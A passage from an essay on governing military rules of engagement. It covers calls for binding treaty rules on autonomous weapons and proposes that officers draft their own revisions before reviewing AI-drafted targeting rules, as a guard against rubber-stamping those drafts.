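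Governments can also agree on limits. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, after years of talks had struggled to produce any. On 24 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC (2026)). A treaty could ban some weapons and restrict where others operate, but governments could not revise it as quickly as ISAF revised its rules, sometimes twice in a year.

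AI systems could help most with interpretation, because they can compare far more incidents than a small staff can. But people might approve the rules that AI drafts without thinking. Droege warned that the speed of decision-support systems might lead officers to approve targets this way. Doing so with rules would matter more, since a bad rule affects every later strike. An officer who had never had to judge a strike would also be poorly equipped to spot a bad draft.

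Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train both with and without AI, and armies could take the same approach to revising the rules. Before seeing the software's draft, a few officers would read a sample of the cases, including the villagers' accounts, and write down what they would change. Where their changes differed from the draft, somebody would have to find out why. This would take days rather than minutes, but it would test the draft and give the officers practice in the judgment they need to approve it.
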